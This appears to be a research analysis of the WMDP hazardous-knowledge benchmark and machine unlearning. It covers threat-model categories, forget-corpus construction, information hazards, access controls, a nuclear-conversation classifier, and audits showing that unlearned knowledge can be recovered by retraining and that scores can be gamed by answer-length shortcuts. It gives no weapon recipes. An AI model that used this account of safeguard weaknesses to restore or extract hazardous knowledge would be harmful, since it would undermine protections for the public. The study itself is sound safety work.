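The chemistry threat model covers explosives as well as chemical weapons. It has five stages: obtaining the starting materials, synthesising the compound, purifying and checking it, moving it to the target undetected, and deploying it. Li and colleagues assume that the attacker wants to avoid attention from police and regulators, and so usually works outside a regulated laboratory and can't buy from large chemical suppliers. Their sourcing and purification categories therefore emphasise methods that work under these conditions.

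In principle this is a helpful way to separate hazardous chemistry from ordinary chemistry, since a professional chemist has proper equipment and rarely needs to know how to manage without it. But the questions follow that line only in part:

| Category | Questions |
|---|---|
| General knowledge | 127 |
| Synthesis | 78 |
| Deployment mechanisms | 65 |
| Miscellaneous | 42 |
| Sourcing and procurement | 41 |
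| Analysis and verification | 21 |
| Purification | 19 |
| Bypassing detection | 15 |

The largest category, 31% of the 408 chemistry questions, covers the basic science of the target materials and their properties. The miscellaneous category includes questions about how people are likely to respond after an attack, which emergency planners also need to know. Another 80 questions cover deployment and avoiding detection, whereas the biology set covers release mainly through questions about past weapons and attacks.

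Li and colleagues built no forget corpus for chemistry because they doubted that unlearning it would be worth the loss of general ability. They did not test this judgement by unlearning chemistry and measuring the damage. They may have hesitated because documents representing the table's general knowledge category would probably contain a lot of chemistry that students and industrial chemists use.

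The same reasoning seems to apply to cybersecurity. The WMDP Benchmark acknowledges that most knowledge in that field is dual-use but includes a forget corpus for it anyway. A developer who agrees with the decision not to build one for chemistry has some reason to be cautious about the cybersecurity corpus too.

Some of the difficulty comes from using one benchmark both to measure knowledge and to decide what to remove. Questions about background knowledge are useful for measurement, because a model that can't answer them is unlikely to manage the harder steps, but they are poor targets for removal because so many other people need the answers. Li and colleagues dealt with this in chemistry by using the questions only for measurement, so a developer who wants a model to forget chemical weapons has to find documents for unlearning elsewhere.

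### Revisions after the first release

The first version of WMDP, from March 2024, had 4,157 questions. The version that Li and colleagues published at a machine learning conference that July has 3,668. The project's release notes, reproduced on the open-source software index Ecosyste.ms, list some of the changes. Within days of the release, the team corrected a fault in how they had shuffled the answers to the cybersecurity questions. In April they fixed formatting errors and removed two groups of questions.

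One group consisted of cybersecurity questions that were too long to run easily in batches, which had nothing to do with how hazardous they were. The other consisted of biology questions with too little dual-use potential, and people at Google DeepMind and OpenAI helped with this group, according to the notes. At least two experts had already checked each of these questions, so specialists evidently disagreed about where harmless biology ends. The outside readers thought too much biology was being treated as hazardous.

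The revisions also make it risky to compare results from before and after April 2024. Yi-34B's cybersecurity score before unlearning rose from 46% in the first version of Li and colleagues' paper to 50% in the later one.

### From questions to forget documents

The questions can show that a model has lost some knowledge, but unlearning also requires documents to train on. Li and colleagues decided not to use the questions for unlearning because they wanted methods that could generalise from a limited sample to a whole area of hazardous knowledge. A model that unlearned the test questions directly might fail the test and still know the related material.

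In the first version of their method, which they called CUT, the experts' topics entered the training both through documents and through a list of keywords. For each keyword $k$, they gave the original model one short prompt telling it that it was a novice at the topic and another telling it that it was an expert. They then subtracted one set of activations from the other:

$$h(k) = M(\text{novice at } k) - M(\text{expert at } k)$$

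Here $M$ gives the activations at one layer of the model, and $h(k)$ is a direction meant to represent a lack of knowledge about the topic. Training pushed the model's activations on the forget documents in that direction. In April 2024 the team replaced CUT with RMU, which pushes activations in a random direction and needs no keywords, so only the documents define the target. According to the release notes on Ecosyste.ms, the results were similar, so naming the topics to the model seems to have added little.

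### The biology corpora

The biology forget corpus is a collection of papers from PubMed, a database of biomedical research. It includes the papers that the question writers used as sources. The *WMDP Benchmark* page on Hugging Face, a site where researchers share models and datasets, lists about 24,500 entries in this corpus. If each entry is one paper, there are about 19 papers for every biology question. Many presumably cover the surrounding topic rather than the answer to any one question.

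Choosing documents this way saves work because the experts have already found much of the relevant literature while writing the questions. But it means that the test and the forget corpus share sources. If a model's score falls after it unlearns these papers, that shows it has lost material from them, but it is weaker evidence that the model has lost hazardous biology that appears only in other papers. Questions from papers outside the corpus would make a more independent test.

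Research papers are also a coarse unit for selecting what a model should forget. A paper on a dangerous topic may contain ordinary cell biology, standard statistics and a general introduction to the field, none of which the model needs to forget. If the whole paper goes into the forget corpus, nothing in the training data marks the paragraphs that led the experts to choose it.

To build the matching retain set, Li and colleagues sampled PubMed papers from across general biology. They left out every paper in the forget corpus, then used keywords to exclude papers on the topics of the biosecurity questions. This filtering reduces the chance of retaining hazardous papers, but because keywords can't distinguish harmful uses of a term from harmless ones, it might also exclude a paper on vaccine safety that mentions a listed topic. It might also miss a paper that describes hazardous work in unusual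 vocabulary.

The exclusion is likely to remove many of the harmless papers that most resemble the forget corpus, which are the examples a model would most need to learn the difference between the two. The resulting retain set can protect knowledge of botany or general cell biology more easily than knowledge from the legitimate study of viruses. A broader list of excluded keywords widens this gap.

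Li and colleagues released biology and cybersecurity retain sets for other researchers to try, but used encyclopedia text as the retain set in their own unlearning runs.

### The cybersecurity corpora and the rating rule

For cybersecurity, the team collected passages from GitHub, a code-sharing site, using about twenty search terms that ranged from general phrases for offensive work to names of specific techniques. Ordinary security testing also uses some of these techniques, so the search was bound to return defensive tools, reading lists and other material along with attack instructions.

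The team prompted Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct, an open-weight language model, to explain its reasoning about each passage and then rate it from 0 to 10. The scale ran from no technical content related to offensive cybersecurity (0) to very detailed technical content (10). The team kept only passages rated 9 or higher.

The instructions also said to count a passage as offensive material only if it contained procedures, details or code that would let a reader carry out an attack, with enough technical detail and clear directions. They excluded textbooks, lists of resources, licences and even code on offensive subjects if the text did not give enough detail on its own to perform an operation. Under this rule, a long history of a famous computer virus should receive a low rating, while a short tutorial with working steps should receive a high one.

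The cybersecurity rating rule defines hazardous material much more narrowly than the biology corpus does. A review article on a dangerous area of virology could belong in the biology forget corpus because of its subject, but the equivalent article on computer security would fail that rule. This probably helps explain why the cybersecurity corpus has only about 1,000 entries on Hugging Face, compared with 24,500 for biology.

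The narrower rule should preserve more legitimate knowledge, since it leaves out general explanations that students and defenders read. But it doesn't fit well with targeting proxies instead of recipes, because it selects the passages that most resemble recipes. The passages were already public on GitHub, though, and instructions for a known technique are far from a plan to attack a power grid.

Because the rule is to rate each passage "by itself", a passage that supplies one missing step, and is harmless without the others, should receive a low rating. The forget corpus would then omit ten such passages even if an attacker could assemble them into a method. The rating also doesn't depend on whether defenders need the same instructions. A guide to testing one's own network for weaknesses can contain every detail that an intruder would want, so it could easily receive a 9.

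The experts chose the topics, but a language model, Mixtral-8x7B, rated the passages to determine which to keep. This made it possible to sort a large collection cheaply, though with less expertise. The model answered only 52% of the WMDP cybersecurity questions correctly. Its ratings may still be sound, because recognising clear instructions is easier than answering those questions. But a weak model could mistake confident technical language for a method that works. The high rating threshold offers some protection by excluding doubtful passages, though it also excludes any hazardous ones that the model rated too low.

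For the cybersecurity retain set, the team searched GitHub using six terms for ordinary computing subjects, such as databases, operating systems and web development. None of the terms concerned security, so passages about defence could appear only by chance, even though the experts had kept defensive knowledge out of the questions to protect it. An unlearning method that uses this retain set would have plenty of examples of harmless programming, but few or none of how to secure a system.

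### A comparison with textbook subjects

Li and colleagues also built forget corpora for economics, law and physics, so that researchers could practise unlearning on harmless subjects. These were much simpler to make. The team split openly licensed textbooks, from high school to graduate level, into paragraphs and removed contents pages, indexes and most of the equations and exercises. They needed no threat model or rating rule, because the textbook writers had already decided what belonged to each subject.

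They chose these three subjects because each seemed fairly separate from the rest of MMLU, the general knowledge test. This was largely true for economics. When they used RMU to make Zephyr-7B forget it, the model's score on neighbouring econometrics fell by only four points (from 46% to 41%, after rounding). But when they made the model forget law, its score on jurisprudence, which they had wanted to preserve, fell from 71% to 37%, even though they had used textbooks to define what it should forget.

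## Who decides what is too dangerous to collect or publish

Li and colleagues released their economics, law and physics corpora publicly, since a collection of textbooks poses no danger. They were more careful with biology, even though the papers in that corpus came from a public database. Experts had searched a large literature for the parts that bear on weapons, and releasing the corpus would give others the results of that search. Anyone with the corpus could also train an unlearned model on it to restore the knowledge the model lost, as Li and colleagues did in cybersecurity.

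Whoever builds such a corpus must decide what to leave out and who may have a copy. Biologists and security specialists argued about similar decisions long before AI developers faced them.

### Why a collection of public documents can be hazardous

Bostrom (2011), in *Information Hazards*, catalogues ways true information can cause harm. A data hazard is specific information, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen. An idea hazard is a general idea that can cause harm even without the details, because a capable person can work them out. An attention hazard requires no new information. An adversary has to search many possible ways to do harm for the ones most likely to succeed, and anyone who points out a promising few shortens the search.

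Experts who build a corpus of proxy knowledge try to keep the worst data hazards out, but they can't avoid creating an attention hazard. Bostrom observes that the more precisely defenders identify their greatest weaknesses, the more useful their conclusions are to an enemy. By the same reasoning, a carefully chosen forget corpus is a more useful guide for an attacker than a carelessly chosen one.

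The risk of publicising easily discovered information depends on who the likely attackers are. Lewis, Millett and colleagues (2018), in *Information Hazards in Biotechnology*, argue that if the only likely attackers are a few sophisticated groups, such information can be shared widely, because those groups probably have it already. If there are many unsophisticated attackers, publicising it is risky, because many of them would not find it on their own. Most of the worry about chatbots concerns this second situation, so the fact that everything in a corpus is already online is only a partial defence of it.

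Lewis and colleagues also compare a dangerous project to a puzzle. A piece is less hazardous when many others are missing, and the most hazardous piece is the one that is hardest to find. A forget corpus puts many pieces in one place, which makes each more useful than it was in its original journal.

Esvelt (2018) argues in *Inoculating science against potential pandemics and information hazards* that each link to an already public hazard makes the dangerous details a little easier to find, and the whole community bears the risk, even though adding a link seems almost harmless. He deliberately left the citations out of his own paragraph on such hazards. His main example is a team that assembled horsepox, a relative of smallpox, from synthetic DNA. Specialists already knew this was possible, but most other people learned it from the news coverage.

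Using a corpus for training adds a risk that Bostrom and Esvelt did not have to consider. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper et al., 2025) discusses attackers who want to put hazardous knowledge back into an open-weight model. An attacker who can run a hundred steps of further training can probably run thousands, so limited computing power is a weak obstacle. A lack of good training data may be a stronger one. WMDP was expensive to make, and O'Brien and colleagues think that a truly hazardous collection could be substantially harder to produce. They add that the link between the effort spent on such a collection and the damage it could do is poorly understood. But if a lack of data is the main obstacle, publishing a good forget corpus would give attackers what they would struggle most to produce.

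Keeping the collection private reduces these risks but doesn't eliminate them. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter article *Measuring and Reducing Hazardous Knowledge in LLMs* cites possible leaks and theft as a reason to use an unlearning method that doesn't require the hazardous information.

### How the WMDP team screened its questions

At the start of the WMDP review, Li and colleagues asked experts to flag any question that seemed sensitive according to their own view of the risks, and immediately removed a question if even one expert flagged it. Most of the concerns were about biology and chemistry, so two additional experts then judged every question in those two sets, but not the cybersecurity questions.

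Outside lawyers also assessed the benchmark against two sets of US export rules. The International Traffic in Arms Regulations cover military technology, and the Export Administration Regulations cover goods and technology with both civilian and military uses. This review protects the publisher from breaking the law, but it is a limited test of danger because the rules are meant to control exports, not what information a language model should contain.

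Removing a question after one objection is a cautious rule, and it becomes more cautious as the number of reviewers grows. Suppose that each of $k$ reviewers independently has a probability $q$ of flagging a certain question. The chance that the question is removed is

$$P(\text{removed}) = 1-(1-q)^k$$

If any reviewer can remove a question, and each independently has a 30% chance of doing so, three reviewers will remove it 66% of the time. So a question that most experts consider acceptable will probably be left out. In science at large, the same effect makes publication more likely. As Esvelt notes, a single well-meaning scientist can permanently release a technological hazard, so the more people who could publish a finding, the more likely it is that one of them will consider it safe.

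Li and colleagues concede that, even with this review, their benchmark might serve as a "roadmap for malicious use". They present the screening as a way to reduce that risk and don't claim to have eliminated it.

### How far experts agree about hazard

The available evidence suggests that experts often disagree. If they nearly always agreed, $q$ would be close to zero or one and the formula would matter little. In one study, 18 people with experience of reviewing dual-use research and 49 synthetic biology students used a framework adapted from US government guidance to assess four real projects. They rated the risks and benefits and recommended ways to manage them. For some projects, the experienced reviewers' risk ratings covered four of the five possible levels. Participants also disagreed substantially about what to do.

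A whole research project is harder to judge than a multiple-choice question, so the WMDP reviewers may have agreed more often. But the people in this study shared a written framework, while the WMDP experts who first flagged questions relied on their own models of the risk. Four projects are also too few to show how often people disagree this widely.

This disagreement is partly about facts, such as how difficult a technique is for a beginner, and partly about how to weigh risks against benefits, which more information about the technique won't settle. In *Anonymous answers*, a collection of views gathered by the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, biosecurity experts disagree over whether their field is too cautious about information hazards or not cautious enough. One expert thinks people underestimate malicious actors and therefore need to discuss the threats, while taking great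 care not to give away recipes.

The dispute over H5N1 avian influenza shows how long such disagreements can last. In 2011, a virologist reported that his team had made the virus contagious between mammals in the lab, and another team reached the same general conclusion by a different method. A US government advisory board recommended against publishing either paper. Opponents of publication feared that the sequences would make it much easier to create a damaging strain, while supporters wanted people who monitor wild viruses to know which changes to look for. After a moratorium and many high-level meetings, governments mostly allowed such research to resume, with new checks before funding. But Lewis and colleagues consider the arguments about publication largely unresolved.

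They conclude that no clear line separates biological information that could only do harm from information that everyone can safely have. Even a discovery about how a common drug works could help someone alter a pathogen to resist it. They consider official lists of dangerous organisms and experiments useful for regulation, but think hazardous work can easily fall outside them. A forget corpus still needs a line, because each document is either in it or not. The choice of experts and the rule for combining their opinions therefore help determine what the model forgets.

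### Who can download a corpus

The WMDP questions are public. One copy has a password, but the password appears next to the download link in the project's description, reproduced on Ecosyste.ms. The password won't stop a person, but it may keep automated programs from collecting the questions as training data, which would spoil the test.

The biology forget corpus is more restricted. To get it, researchers fill in a form from SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation that worked on WMDP, with their name, email address, institutional affiliations and every collaborator who might have access. Academic researchers also name the senior scientist responsible for their work. Everyone agrees not to share the corpus without explicit permission.

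This leaves a record of who has the papers and probably deters the merely curious, but it is a light check. Applicants without an institution can write "N/A", and the form tells them to send an email if the corpus hasn't arrived within 24 hours, which leaves little time to investigate anyone. The organisers also can't take back a copy from someone who breaks the agreement. This level of control may suit a collection of published papers, but it would be inadequate for documents that contained the hazardous knowledge itself.

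O'Brien and colleagues faced a different decision because filtering biology out of a model's training data left them with a large set of removed documents. They published their models and code but withheld those documents out of "an abundance of caution". They judged that the rest of the release added little risk because they had worked only with existing proxy datasets, introduced no new attacks and trained models weaker than others already available.

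Withholding the removed documents stops people from downloading them, but a capable group could probably recreate much of the set, because the filter worked on text from a public dataset and its code is available. The team's run took about a day and a half on 80 high-end processors, which is expensive for an individual but affordable for many organisations. Much of the recreated set would be harmless biology, because the team preferred to remove too much rather than miss relevant documents. An attacker would still have to find the useful parts, so the smaller WMDP corpus, which experts chose, may be the greater attention hazard.

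### Nuclear knowledge and the problem of classified facts

In biology, experts can usually read the hazardous material and decide how much to share. But much of the critical information about nuclear weapons is classified, so an AI company can't lawfully collect it and its staff might not recognise it in a model's answer. The company could still have a model unlearn public proxy material, such as parts of reactor physics, but only people with security clearance could tell whether the model had also unlearned the classified information.

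According to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024), President Biden used an October 2024 memorandum to call on the Energy Department and other agencies to run AI safety tests in classified settings. By then the department's National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) was already working with Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. NNSA staff spent a year probing the models for dangerous nuclear knowledge in a secure environment.

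In August 2025 the two announced a classifier that labels conversations about nuclear technology as concerning or benign. The classifier does not change what the model knows, so it is an alternative to unlearning. But its builders, like those of a forget corpus, had to define dangerous knowledge for a training procedure without disclosing it.

The NNSA used what it had learned from the year of testing to write a list of indicators that separate possible weapons development from discussions of energy, medicine or policy. It wrote the list at a classification level that Anthropic's staff could read, and they turned it into the classifier. Anthropic couldn't give the government its users' confidential conversations, so it used example prompts from the NNSA to generate hundreds of artificial ones, some concerning and some benign. It ran these through the classifier and sent the results to the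 NNSA, which checked the scores against the correct labels. The two sides then refined the system and repeated the process.

In the preliminary test, the classifier caught 94.8% of the concerning prompts and wrongly flagged none of the benign ones. It labelled 96.2% of all prompts correctly. These figures reveal the make-up of the test. If a fraction $p$ of the prompts was concerning, and all the errors were missed ones, then

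$$1 - 0.962 = (1 - 0.948)\,p$$

so $p$ is about 0.73, which means that only about a quarter of the prompts were benign. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* puts the total at more than 300, which would make about 80 benign prompts. A classifier that wrongly flagged 3% of benign conversations would have a reasonable chance, roughly one in eleven, of making no mistakes on a set that small.

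A small error rate matters because concerning conversations are rare in real use. If one nuclear conversation in a thousand is concerning and the classifier wrongly flags 1% of the others, fewer than one flag in ten will be correct. When Anthropic applied the classifier to part of Claude's traffic, news from the Middle East had led many people to discuss nuclear weapons, and the classifier flagged some of these harmless conversations. A second system, which reviews several flagged conversations together, identified them as discussions of current events. The classifier also caught deliberately concerning prompts from Anthropic's testers, who did not know it was running.

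The arrangement shows that a company can build a safeguard for facts it isn't allowed to see if someone who knows them defines the boundary and checks the results. It works less well as a model for unlearning, because indicators of a suspicious conversation can be fairly general, while unlearning requires documents close enough to the hazardous facts to make the model forget them. The public also has to trust the two parties, since no outsider can see the indicators and judge whether they cover the right things.

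Anthropic offered its approach to other companies through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. The Forum says on its *AI-Nuclear Workstream* page that it will publish material from this work only after domain experts have reviewed it, because of information and attention hazards.

### Proposals to sort biological data into tiers

No government agency classifies biological research as extensively as nuclear weapons design, and most biological data is open. In 2026 several groups proposed restricting a small part of it. In *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern*, Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues (2026) define five Biosecurity Data Levels, numbered 0 to 4, with technical restrictions matched to the risk at each level. They also propose rules for newly created data, so that someone considers the hazard before a dataset goes online.

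The levels depend on how much training on a type of data would help an AI model gain "capabilities of concern", such as predicting which variants of a pandemic pathogen would spread more easily. This differs from asking whether a document would help a human reader, and its practical advantage is that researchers could in principle test a classification by training models with and without the data and comparing what the models can do. For the highest levels, however, that experiment would itself be dangerous.

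Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026) reports that the proposal would leave most biological data open and protect only a narrow band, including datasets that link a virus's genes to traits such as transmissibility or immune evasion. Jassi Pannu, one of the researchers behind the proposal, said the concern is specialised models for biological research, not ordinary versions of ChatGPT or Claude.

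The levels would therefore not give a chatbot developer a ready-made forget corpus, but they could help the developer exclude restricted datasets from training without having to judge, or even read, each one. However, attackers can learn what to look for from a public list of the most restricted data types. Adopting a tier system means accepting this attention hazard in return for making the data itself harder to obtain.

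The idea has considerable support. *Biological data governance in an age of AI* (Bloomfield, Black and colleagues, 2026) cites an appeal on preventing the misuse of AI in biology that more than 100 researchers endorsed, though endorsing the appeal is not the same as endorsing these particular tiers. *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (Owens, 2026) describes an August 2026 report from RAND, a policy research organisation, which recommends protecting biological tools and datasets as part of a nine-measure system. The report's lead author, Steph Guerra, was more concerned about open academic data than about companies' data, which is usually proprietary and so already restricted. She suggested building large datasets for curing diseases while giving legitimate scientists tiered access to the data most open to misuse.

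The main objection is that legitimate scientists would have to wait. *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026) praises the proposal but asks how it would have worked in the early days of the outbreak, when speed mattered most. Biohub already restricts the use of some keywords and sequences with its biological models, and its *Request for Research Access* tells scientists that reviewing a request to use them may take up to 30 days. That delay is a nuisance in ordinary research but could be a serious loss in a new epidemic. A tier system would need a faster procedure for emergencies, and someone with the authority to start it.

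Reviews also need funding. A university laboratory that controls access to a dataset, instead of posting it online and moving on to other work, has to check applicants and maintain a service for years. Academic committees give little credit for this work, so the laboratories that produce much of the open data have little reason to take part unless funders or journals require it.

### Checking a target that outsiders cannot see

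The case for secrecy is strongest where a mistake would be permanent. A team can't recall copies of a corpus it has published, so a wrong decision to withhold one is easier to correct. Lewis and colleagues add that uncertainty about a hazard is usually a reason for caution, because underestimating a hazard tends to do more harm than overestimating it.

Secrecy can also keep errors from being found. In 2013, researchers reported a new type of botulinum toxin and said that existing antitoxins did not neutralise it. Since no treatment was known, they obtained permission to publish without the genetic sequence. This kept the sequence from potential attackers, but severely limited how many laboratories could work on a treatment or check the claim. When other laboratories later received samples, they found that an existing antitoxin did work. Lewis and colleagues use the case to show that too much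 caution can make the risk harder to measure.

A secret forget corpus could contain similar errors for years. Outsiders helped correct WMDP within weeks because they could read the questions. They have much less information about commercial models. O'Brien and colleagues noted in 2025 that several leading developers had mentioned filtering hazardous content from their training data, but none had given precise details of what they removed, how much, or how they judged the result. A biologist can't tell from such statements whether a model lacks a few dangerous papers or most of virology, and a security specialist can't tell whether the filter missed something important.

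Secrecy may attract adversaries. Bostrom points out that an adversary who notices an attempt to hide an idea may infer that it is valuable. A developer that announces it holds a secret collection of the most dangerous biology therefore alerts potential thieves to the collection's value.

A developer can reduce this conflict by keeping the documents private and publishing the categories, the selection rule, the number of documents and the error rate on a sample. Readers can criticise the WMDP team's rule for rating hacking passages, for example, without seeing them. Broad categories still draw some attention to a subject, but they save an attacker much less work than a list of papers.

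Some errors can be found only by reading the documents, so someone trustworthy has to read them. Lewis and colleagues favour intermediate arrangements, such as verifying who gets access to particular information. Esvelt proposes a more elaborate arrangement for companies that make DNA to order. Experts would add hazardous sequences to a private database without seeing one another's entries, and encryption would let a company check an order without revealing either the order or the database. This works because the check only has to find exact matches. Unlearning, however, uses the text itself, so at least the people who run the training need the documents.

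Hidden test questions are easier to manage, because their owners can run the test themselves and publish only the scores. Li and colleagues did this with the 122 sensitive biology questions they withheld. Zephyr-7B scored about the same on those as on the public biology questions, both before and after unlearning, and the team took this as evidence that the public set is a reasonable proxy. Nobody outside the team can repeat the comparison or judge how much more dangerous the withheld questions are. The result would be more convincing if an independent body wrote its own hidden questions and ran them on developers' models, as the NNSA could do for nuclear weapons.

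## Audits of what the questions and corpora contain

Outsiders can inspect both the WMDP questions and the forget corpora. Some have checked whether the forget documents contain what the questions test, and others whether a model can answer the questions without knowing the biology or computer security involved. These checks can't establish how dangerous the tested knowledge is, but they matter because researchers usually judge unlearning by how far a model's WMDP score falls.

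### How much of the test the corpus covers

In *SHRED*, Hu, Rostami and colleagues (2026) introduced an unlearning method that can remove only information that appears in the forget documents. It lowered a model's score on the WMDP cybersecurity questions by just three to five points. To explain the small drop, they compared the questions with the corpora. They searched the corpus for every word of seven or more characters in each correct answer, except very common words, and counted the question as a match if any of these words appeared anywhere.

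By this measure, 92.9% of the biology questions matched, but only 46.1% of the cybersecurity questions did. A match is weak evidence that the corpus contains the answer. Searching for words from the questions instead of the answers produced a match for practically every question in both fields.

The biology figure is especially hard to interpret. The biology corpus has more than twenty times as many entries as the cybersecurity corpus, so a long word that biologists often use will probably appear somewhere in it even if no paper answers the question. Hu and colleagues read none of the biology matches by hand. Still, there is reason to expect real overlap, because the corpus includes the papers that the question writers used as sources.

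They read five of the cybersecurity matches, and four were coincidences. In one of these, the question used "address" for a location in a program's memory, while the passage used it for the identifier of a network card. The fifth question asked about a command in a hacking tool, and the corpus showed the same command with a different setting. A model could work out the answer by analogy, but the passage doesn't state it.

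If one match in five is real, the share of cybersecurity questions that the corpus teaches is

$$46.1\% \times \tfrac{1}{5} \approx 9.2\%$$

or about 180 of the 1,987 questions. Hu and colleagues put it at 10 to 15%, which would require 22 to 33% of the matches to be real. They don't explain the difference.

A sample of five is too small to support either figure. Even if the sample were random, the 95% confidence interval for one real match in five would run from 0.5% to 72%, which would put the share of questions that the corpus teaches between 0.2% and 33%. If half of all the matches were real, a random sample of five would still contain at most one real match 19% of the time. The sample also wasn't random. It consisted of the first five matching questions, which may share a writer or a topic. The audit shows only that some matches are accidental.

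Hu and colleagues treat 46.1% as an upper limit, but their search could also miss real overlap. It ignores answers made up of short words or abbreviations, and it would miss passages that teach a fact in different words from the answer. Running the same search on the wrong answers would have been a useful control. If their words appeared in the corpus just as often, a match would not be evidence that the corpus teaches the right answer.

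Thaker, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, found another sign of a mismatch between the WMDP corpora and questions. A classifier they trained on the corpora did no better than chance at separating WMDP questions from general knowledge questions. They suspected this was because scraped articles look very different from multiple-choice questions, so the result may reflect format more than subject matter.

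Low overlap between the questions and the forget corpus isn't necessarily a fault. Hu and colleagues describe WMDP as assuming that models learned the tested knowledge from that corpus. But Li and colleagues meant unlearning to generalise beyond the documents, and only questions from outside the corpus can test that.

The drawback is that such questions make it hard to tell generalisation from damage. Li and colleagues reported that RMU lowered Zephyr-7B's cybersecurity score from 44% to 28%, a fall of 16 points. Suppose that the corpus taught 15% of the questions, and that the model answered all of those correctly before unlearning and only guessed at them afterwards. That would account for a fall of

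$$0.15 \times (100 - 25) \approx 11 \text{ points}$$

at most. If the 15% estimate is anywhere near right, RMU must also have lowered the score on questions that the corpus doesn't cover. Li and colleagues could count this as successful generalisation. Hu and colleagues attribute it to a broader disruption of the model's reasoning about the field. Comparing the corpus with the questions can't settle which is right.

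### Skills and repeated questions

Some questions don't depend on a stored fact that unlearning could remove. One of the five that Hu and colleagues read asks for the output of a short program, which a model has to find by tracing the code step by step. The many other cybersecurity questions on reading code or network data are much the same. If unlearning made a model worse at careful reasoning, the model could miss these questions even if it still remembered everything it knew about hacking.

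Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, wanted to retrain an unlearned model on some of the facts it had supposedly lost and see whether it recovered the others. This test is fair only if knowing some of the facts doesn't help with the rest. They found WMDP unsuitable for this because it contained skill questions written from shared templates, questions that relied on the same information, and at least one duplicate.

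Deeb and Roger removed the skill questions by searching for typical phrases. They then converted the remaining questions and answers into embeddings, lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning, and dropped those that were too similar to others. This left 785 of the 3,260 biology and cybersecurity questions. They filtered very aggressively and say that most of the questions they dropped were false positives, so the result doesn't show that three-quarters of WMDP is redundant. But the repetition makes WMDP weaker evidence than its size suggests. A researcher who trains a model on a random half of the questions and tests it on the other half may also be testing some of the facts it was trained on.

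### Guessing the answer without the question

Many of the biology questions can be answered from the wording of the answer choices. O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest answer scores 46%, compared with 25% for random guessing. A likely reason is that question writers add details to the correct answer to make sure it is right, and take less care with the wrong ones.

Three language models were tested on the four answer options without the question. Llama 3.3 70B chose the correct answer 55% of the time, Llama 4 Scout 51% and OLMo 2 32B 50%. Llama 3.3 was included because it is unlikely to have memorised the questions, as its training data reportedly ended in December 2023, before WMDP's release.

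Without seeing the question text, all three models chose the correct answer on 405 of the 1,273 biology questions. Random guessing would produce only about 20 such cases. O'Brien and colleagues removed the 405 and called the remaining 868 the robust subset. The models' overall scores imply that they would get only 27 to 34% of those 868 right without the question text. This is close to chance, but partly because the same three models determined which questions to remove. Another model might find clues that they missed.

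The team's other subset hides the options and has the model judge each answer separately, as if filling in a blank after the question. For a question $q$ and an answer $a$ that is $|a|$ tokens long, the score is

$$S(a) = \frac{1}{|a|}\sum_{t=1}^{|a|} \log p(a_t \mid q, a_{<t})$$

Here $p(a_t \mid q, a_{<t})$ is the probability the model gives to the answer's next token, given the question and the earlier part of the answer. The answer with the highest score counts as the model's choice. Dividing by $|a|$ keeps a long answer from scoring lower just because it has more tokens.

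Some questions don't work in this form, such as those with "Both A and C" as an option. O'Brien and colleagues used OpenAI's o3 model to find and remove 197 of these, leaving 1,076 questions. A model never sees the options together, so it can't pick the one that stands out. But it also can't compare them to rule out those it knows are wrong, so it may score lower than on the multiple-choice version with the same knowledge.

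A model that chooses the right answer without seeing the question may be using real knowledge. In *BenchMarker*, Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues (2026) give an example in which the options are a soda can, styrofoam plates, motor oil and medicine. A model might choose the can because it is the only drink, or because it has inferred that the question is about recycling, which takes real knowledge. When they audited 12 other benchmarks, they therefore counted a question as having a shortcut only if models chose the right answer and also guessed the question wrongly.

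O'Brien and colleagues did not make this distinction, so some of the 405 questions they removed may test real knowledge. In one of their examples, the options describe possible functions of a viral enzyme, and a model that knows what the enzyme does could pick the right one without seeing the question. Their results also suggest this. A model they trained on filtered data scored 17 points lower than the unfiltered one on the 405 questions, but only 9 points lower on the robust subset. If the 405 required only test-taking tricks, removing biology from the training data should have made little difference. Alternatively, a model may need to read a lot of biology to recognise what a correct answer usually looks like.

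### What a fall in the score can mean

Suppose a model knows the answers to a fraction $k$ of the questions and guesses the rest with a success rate of $s$. Its score is then

$$A = k + (1-k)\,s$$

Zephyr-7B scored 64% in biology before unlearning. That score implies knowledge of about 52% of the answers if the model guessed at random on the rest ($s = 0.25$), but only 33% if it chose the longest answer on the rest ($s = 0.46$).

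The longest-answer shortcut also affects how to read scores after unlearning. RMU brought Zephyr down 33 points to 31%, but a model with no knowledge of biology would score 46% by always choosing the longest answer. If Zephyr had been relying fully on length, only 18 points of its fall would be lost knowledge, and the other 15 would come from no longer using the shortcut. This is only an illustration, because nobody has shown that Zephyr relied on length to this extent. But a model that never learned the material could score over 40% by using such clues, while a model with equally little knowledge that had stopped using them would score 25%. Comparing a filtered model with an unlearned one on the full set of questions could therefore be misleading.

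A model's WMDP score can also fall because its general abilities have deteriorated. In *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) applied gradient ascent to Zephyr-7B. This lowered its WMDP scores to 25% in biology and 24% in cybersecurity, which is consistent with complete forgetting, but it also lowered its MMLU score from 61% to 24%. They conclude that a low WMDP score alone does not show that a model has forgotten selectively.

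An ordinary MMLU score can miss some of the damage from unlearning. Thaker and colleagues replaced one wrong option in each MMLU question with "SARS-CoV-2", a term that appears often in the unlearning data. The original Zephyr generally did slightly better on the changed questions, but the RMU version, which had kept nearly all of its normal MMLU score, fell almost to the level of random guessing. If one term can disrupt answers about unrelated subjects, some of the fall on WMDP may also be a reaction to vocabulary. *LLM Unlearning Reveals a Stronger-Than-Expected Coreset Effect in Current Benchmarks* (2025) reports a result consistent with this, in which unlearning only the keywords from a small part of the biology corpus produced most of the effect.

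Even if a fall in score reflects biology or cybersecurity knowledge, that knowledge may still be in the weights. Deeb and Roger retrained unlearned models on some of the facts they were meant to forget, then tested them on the others. For facts learned in pretraining, the models recovered at least 88% of their accuracy from before unlearning, whichever unlearning method had been used. This suggests that the methods had mostly hidden the knowledge rather than removed it.

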